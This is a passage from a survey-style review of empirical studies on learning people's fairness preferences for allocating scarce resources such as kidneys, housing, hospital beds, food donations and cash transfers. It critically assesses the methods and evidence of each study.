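Boerstler and colleagues define a person's stability as the share of their answers that match the choice they made more often, so someone who picks A on 8 occasions out of 10 is 80 per cent stable. Average stability was about 99 per cent or higher for the easy comparisons in both studies. For the three hard comparisons in Study Two, it was 86, 86 and 88 per cent, and individual participants ranged from 50 to 100 per cent. Only 5 of the 52 participants gave the same answer every time to each of the six repeated comparisons.

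Two surveys would conflict more often than a stability of 86 per cent suggests, because either one could record the minority answer. Given how much participants varied, two answers picked at random from the same person would differ about a fifth of the time on the hard comparisons, compared with 40 to 50 per cent of the time for answers from two different people. A single survey would still have recorded many answers that the same person would have reversed on another day.

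The researchers also fitted a statistical model to each person's answers in each session, then checked how often the models from different sessions made the same prediction. In Study Two, they checked all 5.76 million possible comparisons. They did the same with models of different people, and with simulated answers that followed one fixed rule without error. The table gives average agreement for random forests, one of the two model types they used.

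| Models compared | Study One | Study Two |
|---|---|---|
| Same person, different sessions | 81% | 80% |
| Different people, all their sessions | 75% | 73% |
| Fixed rule, different sessions | 88% | 89% |

The last row shows that models fitted to a perfectly consistent respondent's answers would still disagree 11 or 12 per cent of the time, because 60 answers are too few to determine a model exactly. In Study Two, this effect accounts for more than half of the disagreement between one person's sessions. Boerstler and colleagues take the remainder as evidence that people change how they decide from one session to the next. However, a person with fixed priorities who sometimes makes mistakes would also show more disagreement than the simulated rule. Simulating answers with a realistic rate of mistakes would have been a better test.

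The paper calls it surprising that models of the same person agreed only slightly more than models of different people. The comparison is uneven, because each model in the same-person comparison used only one session of data, while each model in the different-people comparison used several. The raw answers don't have this problem, and they show a much larger difference.

These results limit what a system can learn about a person's fairness preference from a single session. On the hard comparisons, no model can predict a typical person's individual answers more than about 86 per cent of the time, however well it has learned that person's views. However, the samples were small and mostly American, and the participants were neither doctors nor patients. They also judged which patient should have priority, not how much total benefit to give up for equality, so estimates of $p$ may be more or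 less stable than these answers.

### Noise, repetition and discussion

One reply is that learning algorithms already allow for mistakes. The simpler of the two noise models described earlier gives every answer the same chance of being wrong. The kidney data contradict it, since people changed their answers to 1 per cent of easy comparisons and about 14 per cent of hard ones. The other model, in which mistakes become more likely as the two options get closer in value, fits better. Boerstler and colleagues estimated how much weight each participant gave to each feature and found that participants' answers were less stable when their weights gave two patients similar scores. Part of this association arises because the weights were estimated from the same unstable answers.

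Carelessness is a less likely explanation, because in all three hard comparisons of Study Two, people took longer over answers that went against their usual choice, for example 13.7 seconds on average instead of 9.1. The number of features that differed didn't explain the instability either, since answers were 99 per cent stable in one easy comparison where the options differed in all five features.

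Even with the better noise model, the most informative questions still get the least reliable answers. A good fit also doesn't show that a person has one fixed view, because someone who favours the longest-waiting patient on some days and the youngest on others would also answer least consistently when those two priorities conflict.

Repeating the questions gives a more reliable measure of most people's usual answers. If someone gives their usual answer 86 per cent of the time and their deviations are independent, the majority of three answers matches it 95 per cent of the time. For someone who gives their usual answer 60 per cent of the time, the majority matches it only 65 per cent of the time. The repetitions should also fall on different days, because a mood that lasts through a session would affect every answer in it. This makes participation demanding. Of the 82 people who joined Study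 Two, 29 answered everything.

Combining many people's answers is another way to cancel out random changes. In the closest comparison, participants chose patient A 52.9 per cent of the time, and Boerstler and colleagues argue that the instability makes it hard to be certain of this majority. But random changes pull a majority towards 50 per cent without reversing it. If everyone gave their preferred answer 86 per cent of the time, a result of 52.9 per cent would mean that about 54 per cent of them favoured A. Sampling error is a larger problem, because it is more than 5 percentage points for a sample of 52 people. Averaging can also hide a minority's views, and it doesn't help a tool meant to reflect one doctor's judgment.

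Some people may change their answers because they have no preference between the two patients. Their views are then stable, and the system should learn that they regard the case as a tie. The choice still matters to the patients, however, and a model trained on these answers might always favour the same one. An explicit lottery would at least give both an equal chance.

Discussion might also make people's views more stable. Hosseini describes experiments in which people were more satisfied with a division after they had a chance to change it, alone or as a group. He notes that this may instead be because people tend to value what they helped to make. Satisfaction is also different from consistency, so researchers could ask the same groups again a week later to see whether discussion improves consistency too.

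### One-off judgments and decisions over time

The kidney study follows its respondents over time, but each question concerns a single organ. The other experiments also treat each allocation on its own. Herreiner and Puppe gave participants new partners in every round, so nobody could concede in one round in return for a favour later. Yaari and Bar-Hillel asked about a single shipment of fruit.

If the shipment in their first version arrived every week, Jones could receive eight grapefruit each time, or twelve one week and four the next, with Smith getting the rest. Both plans give each person 1,600 milligrams over two weeks, but under the second, Jones is 600 milligrams ahead after the first week. We can't tell from their answers whether the 82 per cent who equalised a single shipment would want equality every week (anytime fairness) or only equal totals (long-term fairness).

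One result from the bargaining experiment suggests that the path to an outcome matters. In a problem for groups of three, two envy-free divisions led to the same payoffs of 45, 45 and 50. In the first, the objects alone gave one person 40, and the money raised that person to 45. In the second, the objects gave everyone 45, and the money raised one person to 50. Eleven of 17 groups chose the first and four chose the second. Herreiner and Puppe suggest that people think of dividing the objects and dividing the money as two steps, and would rather use the money to reduce inequality than to create it.

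With so few groups, this is only weak evidence, but it fits poorly with the measures in the theory section. A welfare function of the final payoffs rates the two divisions as equally good. Anytime fairness, which also counts the worst-off person's position after the first step, ranks the division that fewer groups chose higher.

The kidney questions in Study Two include a little history, because they state how long each patient has waited. In one comparison, 99.5 per cent of answers favoured a patient who had waited seven years over one who had waited one year. But the patient who had waited longer also had a healthier weight and could work more hours after the transplant, so the answers don't show how much the waiting time mattered.

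Hosseini also suggests that people may prefer a division reached by taking turns to one that is better for somebody and worse for nobody. In his example, three people choose among four items in the order 1, 2, 3, 1. The second person gets an item worth 8 to them, but could have had one worth 9 without making the others worse off. However, the first person values those two items equally. If the first person had started by picking the item worth 8 to the second, taking turns would have led to the better division. An experiment on whether people care about turn-taking for its own sake would therefore need a different example.

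## Experiments that turn people's choices into an allocation rule

Some researchers build an allocation rule from people's votes or comparisons, because knowing which of two divisions people prefer doesn't tell a planner how to divide resources in a new case. In *Human-centered mechanism design with Democratic AI*, Koster, Balaguer and colleagues (2022) trained a rule to win votes in a game that people played for real money. They didn't ask anyone for a fairness formula.

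### A redistribution rule trained to win votes

Four players met online. In each round, every player received coins, put some into a common fund and kept the rest. The computer multiplied the fund by 1.6 and divided it among the players according to a redistribution rule. One player, the "head", received 10 coins a round. The other three, the "tails", each received 2, 4, 6, 8 or 10, depending on the group. These amounts were set at random and stayed the same throughout.

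Koster and colleagues began with three rules from theories of distributive justice. The strict egalitarian rule divides the fund equally. The libertarian rule gives each player 1.6 times their own contribution. The liberal egalitarian rule pays players in proportion to the fraction of their endowment they contribute, so 4 coins out of 4 earn as much as 10 out of 10. Suppose the tails have 4 coins each and contribute them all, while the head contributes 5 out of 10. The table shows how many coins each player ends the round with, and how many the head would have ended with if they had contributed nothing.

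| Rule | Each tail | Head | Head after contributing nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict egalitarian | 6.8 | 11.8 | 14.8 |
| Libertarian | 6.4 | 13 | 10 |
| Liberal egalitarian | 7.8 | 8.9 | 10 |

The libertarian rule is the only one of the three under which the head gains by contributing, but it is also the worst for the tails. In an experiment with 756 people, contributions fell over time under the strict egalitarian rule and rose under the libertarian one. Under the liberal egalitarian rule, the tails contributed more as the game went on, but the head did not.

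To look for a more popular rule, the researchers trained neural networks on data from about 4,000 earlier participants to imitate how people contribute. These virtual players also voted, with probabilities that depended on their payout under each rule relative to their endowment, which had been the best predictor of real votes. The liberal egalitarian rule won a tournament among many mixtures of the three principles. The researchers then used reinforcement learning to train another network to win as many votes as possible against that rule, tested the result on people, added the new data and repeated the process.

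In the final test, new participants played ten rounds under the trained rule and ten under a rival, then voted on which to use for four more rounds. One rival, the "rational" rule, was trained the same way but with virtual players that maximised their own earnings. The table shows the trained rule's share of the vote.

| Coins per tail | Against strict egalitarian | Against libertarian | Against liberal egalitarian | Against "rational" |
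|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 57% | 62% | 44% | 55% |
| 4 | 70% | 67% | 52% | 51% |
| 6 | 63% | 58% | 58% | 67% |
| 8 | 69% | 58% | 51% | 64% |
| 10 | 71% | 60% | 65% | 48% |
| All groups | 66% | 61% | 54% | 57% |

The trained rule beat every rival overall, but its lead over the liberal egalitarian rule was small and came largely from groups with equal endowments. In the most unequal groups, it lost to the liberal egalitarian rule by 162 votes to 210. Koster and colleagues combine these groups with the next most unequal ones and report no reliable difference between the two rules. The experiment therefore gives no reason to prefer the trained rule for very unequal stakeholders, and the liberal egalitarian rule is much easier to explain.

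They also tested the rule against people. They trained 61 former players for up to an hour to divide the fund, and paid them £2 for every vote they won. With 4 coins per tail, the trained rule won 63 per cent of the votes against these referees, who gave the tails too little credit for contributing most of a small endowment and were less willing than the rule to give the head a low payout. The referees had practised on only three games, whereas the network trained on millions of simulated ones, so the result doesn't show that people would do worse with similar experience.

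### Initial wealth, free riders and self-interest

The trained rule uses only the current round's endowments and contributions, so the researchers could plot what it does. Like the liberal egalitarian rule, it pays people according to the fraction of their endowment that they contribute, which reduces the head's initial advantage. Unlike that rule, it returns almost nothing to players who contribute less than about half of their endowment. This discourages players from free riding, which means keeping their own coins while benefiting from other people's contributions.

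The voting model helps explain why the rule favours poorer players. An extra coin raises the ratio of payout to endowment by 0.25 for a tail player with 4 coins, but by only 0.1 for the head player. The same amount of money therefore wins more votes from the tail players.

However, players can vote for a rule for reasons other than fairness. After voting, they said which rule they thought was fairer, which would help the majority and which would be better for them personally. Their answer about personal benefit predicted their votes far better than any other. The experiment shows that a system can learn a rule that most players want to play under, but it is weaker evidence that they consider the rule fair. If players had voted before learning whether they would be the head or a tail, they would have had less reason to favour their own position.

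### Can a majority outvote a minority?

A rule designed to win votes could serve most people at the expense of a few. Koster and colleagues acknowledge this risk but argue that it is less serious in their game because disadvantaged players outnumber advantaged ones, as in real income distributions. They add that designers could include protections for minorities in the training objective, much as laws protect minorities in a democracy. They present the method as a way to develop policies for people to consider, not as a way to let an AI system govern.

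The first reply covers only cases where the minority is rich. Patients with a rare disease are also a minority, and they may be the worst-off people affected.

In unequal groups, the "rational" rule paid mainly the tails, who had three of the four votes. The head soon stopped contributing, the fund shrank and the tails lost out too. In this game, the majority had to treat the head reasonably well because they needed the head's money. People waiting for a kidney or a flat have nothing similar to withhold, so a rule trained on votes would need explicit protection for them.

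### Choosing questions that improve the decision

This approach requires thousands of players and a situation they can repeat. An official choosing a housing policy can't try each option for a year, and may tire after about ten questions. *Robust Active Preference Elicitation* (Vayanos, Ye and colleagues, 2020) addresses this problem. It describes each policy by a list of attributes and assumes that the policy's value to the official is a weighted sum of those attributes. The system starts with every set of weights the official might have, rules some out after each answer, and recommends a policy that does well for all those that remain.

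Policies A, B and C from the first section have average returns of 5, 4.5 and 4.4, and lowest returns of 1, 4 and 4.4. Suppose that an official puts weight $w$ on the lowest return and $1-w$ on the average. A is best if $w$ is below about 0.14, B if it is between 0.14 and 0.2, and C if it is higher. The official's regret is the difference in value between their best policy and the one they get. Before any questions, $w$ could be anything from 0 to 1, and the largest possible regret is 3.4 for A, 0.5 for B and 0.6 for C. A system that minimises worst-case regret therefore recommends B. (The method can also maximise worst-case value, which would favour C.)

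The next table shows what the system would recommend after each possible question, with the largest regret that remains possible.

| Question | After the first answer | After the second answer | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| A or B? | A: recommend A, 0 | B: recommend C, 0.029 | 0.029 |
| A or C? | A: recommend A, 0.025 | C: recommend C, 0.025 | **0.025** |
| B or C? | B: recommend A, 0.2 | C: recommend C, 0 | 0.2 |

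The system asks about A and C. A question that instead showed whether $w$ was above or below 0.5 would halve the range of possible weights, but could leave the worst-case regret at 0.5. Most earlier methods are designed to estimate the weights precisely, while this one asks only about differences that could change the recommendation.

To allow for mistakes, the system sets a limit on the total error across all answers. If that limit is 0.2 in this example, an official who picks C over A might still value A more by up to 0.2. The answer then rules out only weights below 0.1, and the worst-case regret is 0.2. This approach assumes mistakes are likely only when two options are nearly equal in value.

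### Housing in Los Angeles

Vayanos and colleagues developed the method with the Los Angeles Homeless Services Authority in mind. More than 66,000 people were homeless in the area on any given night, and 22,769 housing units had become available in the previous year. The authority used a survey to score people's vulnerability from 0 to 17. Its guidelines recommended permanent housing with support services for scores of 12 or more, short-term rental help for scores of 7 or less, and either option for scores in between. Black and White people received housing at similar rates, but Black people returned to homelessness about twice as often.

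The researchers used records of 22,165 single adults from 16 regional homelessness systems to design 25 alternative policies, and estimated 17 attributes for each. One was the expected number of people still housed after a year, two measured how easy the policy was to understand, and 14 concerned fairness between groups defined by race, age and gender. Because the fairness attributes included the result for the worst-off group in each category, a weighted sum of the attributes can express special concern for that group.

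They then simulated 50 officials with randomly chosen weights. After seven questions, the method always recommended the official's favourite policy when the answers contained no errors, and one of their top six when some did. Even when the system prepared all its questions in advance, one well-chosen question reduced worst-case regret more than ten random ones did on average.

The case study used only simulated officials, whose answers followed the weighted-sum model that the method assumes, so it can't show whether real Los Angeles officials think this way or care about something missing from the 17 attributes.

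### A test with online participants

In *Deploying a Robust Active Preference Elicitation Algorithm on MTurk*, Johnston, Blessenohl and colleagues (2023) tested the method on paid online workers recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk. Participants imagined working in a hospital in May 2020 and compared policies for giving critical-care beds to Covid-19 patients. The researchers generated 25 policies that ranked patients by age and waiting time, and simulated the results using British data. For each policy, participants saw the life-years saved, the overall survival rate, and the chances of getting a bed and of surviving in each of six age groups.

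Each participant answered ten questions chosen by the method and ten chosen at random, in either order, with three unrelated puzzles between the two sets. The system recommended a policy based on each set of answers, and participants then chose between the two policies without knowing which set each came from. Because each person judged both recommendations, differences between people couldn't favour one method.

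Of the 193 people in the analysis, 94 preferred the recommendation based on the questions the method chose and 61 preferred the other, a difference that is unlikely to be due to chance. For the remaining 38, the two recommendations were the same policy or seemed equally good.

This is better evidence than simulated officials can provide, but the experiment compares only two ways of choosing questions and doesn't show that the recommended policy was each person's favourite among the 25. Participants also had a lot to take in, because each policy came with 14 figures and the survey took 6.5 minutes on average, which leaves less than 20 seconds per comparison.

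Johnston and colleagues also found that 128 participants each gave a unique sequence of answers to the chosen questions. They take this as a sign that preferences vary and that one policy would not suit everyone. Random changes in people's answers could produce much of this variety. In the kidney study described earlier, people gave their usual answer to hard questions about 86 per cent of the time. At that rate, two people with identical views would give the same answers to ten hard questions only about 6 per cent of the time.

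If people's preferences do vary, a hospital that can follow only one policy still has to combine the recommendations.

### Priority weights for kidney exchange

In *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values*, Freedman, Borg and colleagues (2020) turned people's choices between patients into weights for a kidney exchange algorithm. A kidney exchange helps patients whose willing donors have incompatible kidneys. If patient 1's donor is compatible with patient 2, and patient 2's donor is compatible with patient 1, they can swap. The algorithm looks for the combination of swaps that allows the most transplants, and several combinations often tie. Participants compared pairs of patient profiles, and the researchers combined everyone's answers into one weight per profile. The algorithm uses these weights to break ties.

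Suppose patient 1 can swap with either patient 2 or patient 3. Both options allow two transplants, so the algorithm picks whichever of patients 2 and 3 has the higher weight. Only the order of the weights matters here, but in other cases their size matters too. If one combination helps patients with weights of 1 and 0.1 and another helps two patients with weights of 0.6, adding up the weights favours the second. Comparisons between individual patients can't show whether people would agree, because nobody has compared the two pairs.

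Using the weights only to break ties limits the harm from wrong weights, because they never reduce the number of transplants. It also prevents the study's participants from choosing fewer transplants in order to help someone in greater need. Because an exchange runs repeatedly, a patient with a low weight could lose one tie after another. A weight that rises with waiting time would give that patient a better chance of eventually receiving a kidney.

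### When people care about the whole allocation

In a standard allocation problem, a planner asks people how much they value each good for themselves and then maximises the total. Shirali, Finocchiaro and Abebe (2024), in *Participatory Objective Design via Preference Elicitation*, examine what this misses if people also dislike inequality. Their analysis is theoretical and involved no participants. They use a standard model from behavioural economics, in which person $i$ values an allocation at

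$$v_i = u_i - \alpha_i\, D_i - \beta_i\, E_i .$$

Here $u_i$ is the value of the person's own share. $D_i$ is the sum of how far the person is behind each better-off person, divided by the number of other people. $E_i$ is the same calculation for how far the person is ahead of each worse-off person. People give the "participatory" planner their $\alpha_i$ and $\beta_i$ as well as the value of each good, and the planner maximises the sum of the $v_i$.

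Suppose two people want goods X and Y. Person 1 values each at 10, while person 2 values X at 8 and Y at 4. For both people, $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are 0.1.

| Allocation | Value of own shares | Total | Value including inequality | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both goods to person 1 | (20, 0) | **20** | (18, −2) | 16 |
| Y to person 1, X to person 2 | (10, 8) | 18 | (9.8, 7.8) | **17.6** |

A planner who asks only about people's own shares gives everything to person 1. The participatory planner moves X to person 2. This lowers the total value of the shares by 2, but raises the total by 1.6 when inequality is included.

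Shirali and colleagues prove that the loss, measured by people's own shares, depends on how much they dislike inequality, not on the size of the group. With coefficients of 0.1, the loss is at most a third of the total for two people, and this bound also approaches a third in very large groups. But when a planner imposes envy-freeness or proportionality, the worst-case loss approaches the whole total as the group grows. The reduction in inequality can be much larger than the loss. For example, if person 2 valued X at 9.99, moving it would barely reduce the total and would remove most of the inequality.

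Individuals can lose far more than the group does. If $n$ people have nearly identical tastes, the standard planner may give almost everything to whoever values the goods slightly more than the others do. Adding even a mild dislike of inequality can then reduce that person's share to about $1/n$ of what it was.

In the example, person 1 prefers the first allocation even after taking inequality into account, valuing it at 18 and the other at 9.8. The participatory planner still chooses the other allocation because person 2 gains more. The values $v_i$ also mix fairness with self-interest, since people in this model usually mind being behind more than being ahead.

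### Reasons to answer dishonestly

A person whose answers affect what they receive may do better by lying. In the example, X moves to person 2 if $\beta_1 + \alpha_2$ exceeds $(10-8)/(10+8)$, or about 0.11, and the sum is 0.2. If person 1 claims not to mind inequality, the sum falls to 0.1 and person 1 keeps both goods.

Payments can remove this incentive. Under a rule that economists call externality pricing, each person pays for the loss their presence causes everyone else. Without person 1, person 2 would get both goods, worth 12. If person 1 answers honestly, person 2 ends up with a value of 7.8, so person 1 pays 4.2 and is left with 5.6. If person 1 lies, person 2 ends up with −2, so person 1 pays 14 and is left with 4.

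Shirali and colleagues also analyse a simpler two-person auction that caps the dislike of inequality each person can report. The auction only loosely limits how far anyone would want to misstate the value of a good. When the true coefficient for dislike of inequality and the cap are both 0.1, the researchers prove only that nobody has reason to report less than 44 per cent or more than 225 per cent of the true value.

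Democratic AI instead set the probability that a rule governed the last four rounds equal to that rule's share of the vote. Each vote therefore changed the probability by 25 percentage points, and nobody could gain by voting for the rule they liked less. Voters could still prefer a rule because it benefited them personally, so an honest vote wasn't necessarily impartial.

Players also couldn't lie about their wealth, because the computer knew everyone's endowment. Under the liberal egalitarian rule, a head with 10 coins who contributed all of them alongside three tails with 4 each would finish the round with 8.8. If the head could hide 6 coins and contribute only the other 4, they would finish with 12.4. The trained rule also pays according to the fraction contributed, so a tax system based on it would need a reliable way to check what people own.

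Vayanos and colleagues assume that officials answer truthfully apart from errors. This is reasonable for one official who will get the recommended policy and has no personal stake in it. If several officials know that a system will average their answers, each has a reason to exaggerate. With two officials, one who wants a weight of 0.6 on the worst-off group and expects the other to say 0.2 can bring the average to 0.6 by saying 1.

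Payments are a poor remedy in the cases that motivate much of this research, since homeless people can't afford them and most countries ban the sale of kidneys. A planner could instead ask people who won't receive anything, as the kidney and Covid-19 studies did. These people have little reason to lie, but also less reason to think carefully.

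## Evidence from working programmes

People who run a programme or depend on it have a stake in its decisions and first-hand experience of them. Much of the evidence on what such people consider fair comes from 412 Food Rescue, a non-profit in Pittsburgh that collects surplus food from shops, caterers and other donors. For each donation, a staff member picks a recipient organisation, such as a food pantry or a shelter, and a volunteer drives the food there.

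### Different ideas of fairness in one service

Lee, Kim and Lizarondo (2017), in *A Human-Centered Approach to Algorithmic Services*, interviewed the manager who matched donations to 238 organisations, along with four donors, five volunteers, staff of five recipient organisations and five clients of a food pantry. They showed people three ways to choose among the organisations that were open and wanted the food. The "efficiency" rule picks the nearest one, the "equality" rule picks one at random, and the "equity" rule picks at random but gives organisations in greater need a better chance.

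Three of the five volunteers considered equality the fairest, one chose equity and one chose efficiency. No donor preferred equality. Most donors stressed short distances, though they also wanted their food to go where it would do the most good. All five clients chose equity. The manager combined distance and need, but admitted that she forgot some organisations and might favour others because they were easy to reach by phone.

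Most recipient organisations favoured equity at first, but that did not settle how to measure need. Three of the five declined to rank the factors that would define equity, and one interviewee could not say whether ten years of hunger should count for more than ten weeks. Recipients also disliked the unpredictability of a lottery, so they cared about the timing of deliveries as well as the total.

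Self-interest explains some of these answers. Volunteers, for example, use their own cars. One volunteer who delivered to outlying black neighbourhoods objected that the efficiency rule would leave those neighbourhoods out. But two recipient organisations near large grocery shops accepted equality or equity even though they might receive less. Each group had only four or five people, so the interviews show that these views exist within one service, but not how common each is.

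### A model of each stakeholder

In *WeBuildAI*, Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2019) then spent a year building an allocation rule with 412 Food Rescue's stakeholders. They recruited three staff members, eight people from recipient organisations, six volunteers and six donors, counting a couple who took part together as one volunteer. Drawing on earlier interviews, the researchers used eight factors: travel time, the number of clients, the neighbourhood's access to food, its median income, its poverty rate, the time since the last donation, the number of recent donations and the type of food.

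In the first session, each participant answered 40 to 50 randomly generated questions about which of two organisations should receive a donation. From the answers, the researchers estimated a list of weights $\beta_i$ for participant $i$. If $x$ and $y$ list the factors for two organisations, the model predicts that the participant will choose $x$ with probability

$$\Pr(x \succ y) = \Phi\big(\beta_i \cdot x - \beta_i \cdot y\big),$$

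where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. Suppose a participant subtracts 0.04 points per minute of travel and adds 0.05 per percentage point of poverty. An organisation 30 minutes away in an area with 30 per cent poverty scores 0.3, and one 10 minutes away with 10 per cent poverty scores 0.1. The model gives the more distant organisation a 58 per cent chance of being this participant's choice. Pardeshi and colleagues later reused the project's utility models in the tests described earlier.

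In the second session, participants wrote their own scoring rules by assigning points to each factor. Thirteen of them then answered another 50 to 100 comparisons to update their learned models. Before the third session, participants answered 50 new questions, which the researchers used to test both kinds of model.

Across the 14 participants with results for both methods, the learned models predicted an average of 83 per cent of answers correctly, compared with 78 per cent for the written rules. The learned models' accuracy ranged from 56 per cent, barely better than guessing, to 94 per cent. The written rule was more accurate for three participants. With 50 questions per person, each individual figure could easily be off by ten percentage points.

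Participants also chose which model represented them better, without being told which was which. Ten of 15 picked the learned model, but for many of them it was the one they had updated most recently. One man from a recipient organisation kept his written rule, although it predicted 76 per cent of his answers while the learned model predicted 90 per cent. He thought policy should follow principles and did not trust his own case-by-case answers.

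The form of the question could also change what people valued. One staff member emphasised travel time when comparing options, because the comparisons reminded her of daily operations, but gave more weight to income and poverty when writing a rule. She eventually chose the model learned from her comparisons because she found it more practical. A volunteer had sometimes favoured large organisations and sometimes small ones, but decided while writing her rule that size should not matter. The sessions therefore helped people form their preferences as well as report them. A study that used only one of the two methods could have produced a different allocation rule.

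### Voting by the models

For each donation, every participant's model ranks the eligible organisations. *WeBuildAI* combines the rankings with the Borda rule, which here gives an organisation one point for each organisation ranked below it. If one model ranks three organisations a, b, c and another ranks them b, c, a, then b wins with three points, a gets two and c gets one. If c is closed that day, a and b tie with one point each, even though neither participant's preference between them has changed.

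All but one participant wanted voting power to depend on a person's role. Averaging their proposals gave the staff 46 per cent of the votes, recipient organisations 24 per cent, volunteers 19 per cent and donors 11 per cent, so the staff and any one other group together hold a majority. Even the donors gave their own group little weight, because their involvement ends once the food leaves the building. If each group's votes are divided equally among its members, each of the three staff members has about 15 per cent of the total and each of the eight recipient organisations has 3 per cent.

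These shares matter because the groups had different priorities. The staff gave most weight to travel time and the time since the last donation, while the other groups spread their weight more evenly across every factor except size. One volunteer thought the combined rule was fair because many people had built it, but trusted 412 Food Rescue less after seeing how little weight its staff gave to poverty and access to food.

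Lee and colleagues argue that participants could hardly gain by misstating their views, because each model votes on many decisions that nobody can foresee. This is convincing for attempts to win a particular delivery, but a pantry in a poor area could benefit over many deliveries by exaggerating how much it cares about poverty. One pantry with 3 per cent of the votes would not gain much, but several with the same incentive could.

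A dispatcher makes the final decision, picking one of the 12 organisations that the rule scores highest. The dispatcher sees each organisation's main strengths and how each group of stakeholders ranked it. Almost all participants wanted a person to keep this role, since dispatchers know things that the eight factors leave out.

### A test on past donations

The researchers retrospectively applied the rule to 1,760 donations from March to August 2018 and compared the results with the dispatchers' choices. The Gini index here runs from 0 (equal) to 100.

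| | Dispatchers | Stakeholders' rule |
|---|---|---|
| Gini index of donations | 68 | **42** |
| Share of donations to the least-served half | about 5% | **about 20%** |
| Most donations to one organisation | 59 | 20 |
| Median poverty rate of recipients' areas | 18.3% | 21.6% |
| Median household income of recipients' areas | $42,255 | $40,275 |
| Median distance | 6.15 miles | **5.5 miles** |

In a simulation, the rule spread donations more evenly and sent more of them to poorer areas, with a slightly shorter median distance. The researchers had built the tool into the organisation's existing software but had not yet used it to direct deliveries. They named a field deployment as their next step.

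The comparison favours the rule in one respect. The simulation excluded organisations that were closed or could not handle the food, but the dispatchers also had to find an organisation that would answer the phone and accept the food, and a volunteer willing to drive there. Some of the longer trips in the records may have been to the dispatchers' second or third choices.

It is also unclear how much of the improvement came from the stakeholders' views. The dispatchers' allocation was uneven partly because they tended to choose organisations they remembered serving recently, a problem that any program considering the whole list avoids. Choosing at random gave a Gini index of 32, more equal than the stakeholders' rule. A comparison with a simple rule written by the staff alone would have shown what the year of consultation added. The index also counts donations per organisation, not per client,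 although the participating recipients served between 20 and 500 clients a month.

Participants said that including many stakeholders made the rule fairer, and most came to see 412 Food Rescue more favourably. This agrees with the idea that people value having a say in a decision as well as its outcome. But the study had no comparison group who saw the same rule without helping to build it, and the interviewers had built the system, which may have encouraged polite answers.

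### Inferring values from past decisions

If a programme has already ranked thousands of people, its priorities may be inferred from the ranking without asking anyone new questions. But a group can rank highly either because it benefits more from help or because the programme gives more weight to its benefits. *What Do Policies Value?* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2025) separates these two reasons by first estimating how much each household would gain and then inferring what values would explain the ranking.

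Suppose a programme ranks households by their gain multiplied by a welfare weight for their group. If it ranks an indigenous household that would gain 3 units above a non-indigenous household that would gain 2, the indigenous weight must be more than two-thirds of the non-indigenous weight. If it also ranks an indigenous household that would gain 2 units below a non-indigenous household that would gain 1.8, the indigenous weight must be less than 0.9 of the non-indigenous weight. Together, the two rankings imply that the programme gives indigenous households less weight, even though it ranked an indigenous household first in one of them.

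The full method allows for several kinds of benefit. It assumes that the value of helping household $i$ is

$$\Delta S_i = w(x_i)\Big(\sum_j \beta_j\, \Delta v_{ij} + \alpha\Big),$$

where $w(x_i)$ is the welfare weight for a household with characteristics $x_i$, $\Delta v_{ij}$ is the estimated effect on outcome $j$, $\beta_j$ is the importance of that outcome and $\alpha$ is the value of giving help whatever its effects. A statistical model then finds the values that make the observed ranking most likely, allowing for some random errors in it.

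They applied the method to PROGRESA, a programme that Mexico's government launched in 1997 to give cash to poor households. The grant averaged 197 pesos a month, about $20 at the time. Its benefits are unusually easy to estimate because, in a randomised trial, 320 villages joined in 1998 and another 186 had to wait until 2000. On average, the grants raised consumption per person by about 16 per cent and reduced young children's sick days, but had almost no effect on school attendance. They raised consumption more for Indigenous households than for others.

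The table shows how household characteristics affected priority in the original ranking, and the welfare weights that explain that ranking. It also gives the weights implied by a revised score from 2003 and the weights Björkegren and colleagues calculated from a 2023 survey of about 420 Mexican residents. The entries are differences in logarithms, so 0.1 means roughly 10 per cent more.

| Characteristic | Priority in original ranking | Implied weight, original | Implied weight, 2003 | Residents' stated weight |
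|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indigenous | 0.61 | **−0.17** | 0.06 | 0.07 |
| Twice the income | −0.16 | −0.13 | −0.05 | −0.05 |
| One more household member | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.02 |
| Head finished middle school | −1.01 | −0.73 | −0.42 | −0.07 |

Indigenous households had high priority, but their implied weight was about 16 per cent lower than that of otherwise similar households because their larger gains would have justified an even higher position. If the programme had weighted all households equally and kept the same values for outcomes, the figure for indigenous households in the first column would have risen from 0.61 to 1.99.

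The estimate's negative sign is less certain than its 95 per cent confidence interval of −0.23 to −0.04 suggests. The estimate becomes positive if each extra peso of consumption is valued equally instead of logarithmically, or if the model uses only who was eligible and ignores the order of the ranking. There is stronger evidence that the weight on indigenous households is much smaller than their priority suggests. An auditor who reported only the negative estimate would overstate the evidence.

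The method can also work in reverse, deriving a ranking of households from a chosen set of values. If only school attendance mattered, the ranking would favour richer and smaller households, because the grants improved their children's attendance more. If only consumption mattered, indigenous households would get even higher priority than they would under equal weights. The expected averages differ less than the rankings do. Valuing only young children's health, for instance, would lower sick days from 0.645 to 0.600 per child per month. People who compare only averages could therefore miss large differences in who receives help.

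### When mistakes look like values

Inferring officials' weights from their rankings depends on the estimated benefits being right. Suppose officials value two groups equally and believe that both would gain 2 units, so they rank them equally. If an analyst estimates that the first group would gain 3 and the second 2, the ranking seems to give the first group only two-thirds of the second's weight. Whether the officials or the analyst misjudged the benefits, the error looks like a bias against the first group.

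Björkegren and colleagues acknowledge that officials may have had different beliefs about the programme's effects. They suggest showing officials the implied weights so that those who disagree with the weights can change the policy. This is a sensible use of the method, but it treats the weights as a description of the policy's effects, not as a record of what anyone wanted.

PROGRESA's officials classified households as poor or not by income per person, then built a score that predicted this classification from characteristics such as housing and occupation. They did not try to rank households by expected benefit. In the estimates, higher consumption accounts for 45 per cent of the programme's value, giving the grant regardless of its measured effects accounts for 55 per cent, and health and schooling account for less than 1 per cent. Yet policy documents emphasised children's health and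 education. A score designed to find poor households can easily favour those whose consumption will rise most, even if its designers cared just as much about schooling.

If every characteristic that affects benefits can also affect the welfare weights, even an analyst with perfect estimates of the benefits can explain any ranking by weights alone and conclude that the programme ignores benefits. The method therefore needs an exclusion restriction, an assumption that some characteristics change a household's benefit but not its weight. Björkegren and colleagues use details of household composition, such as the number of women aged 20 to 34. If two households differ only in such details, a difference in their ranks shows how the policy responds to benefits.

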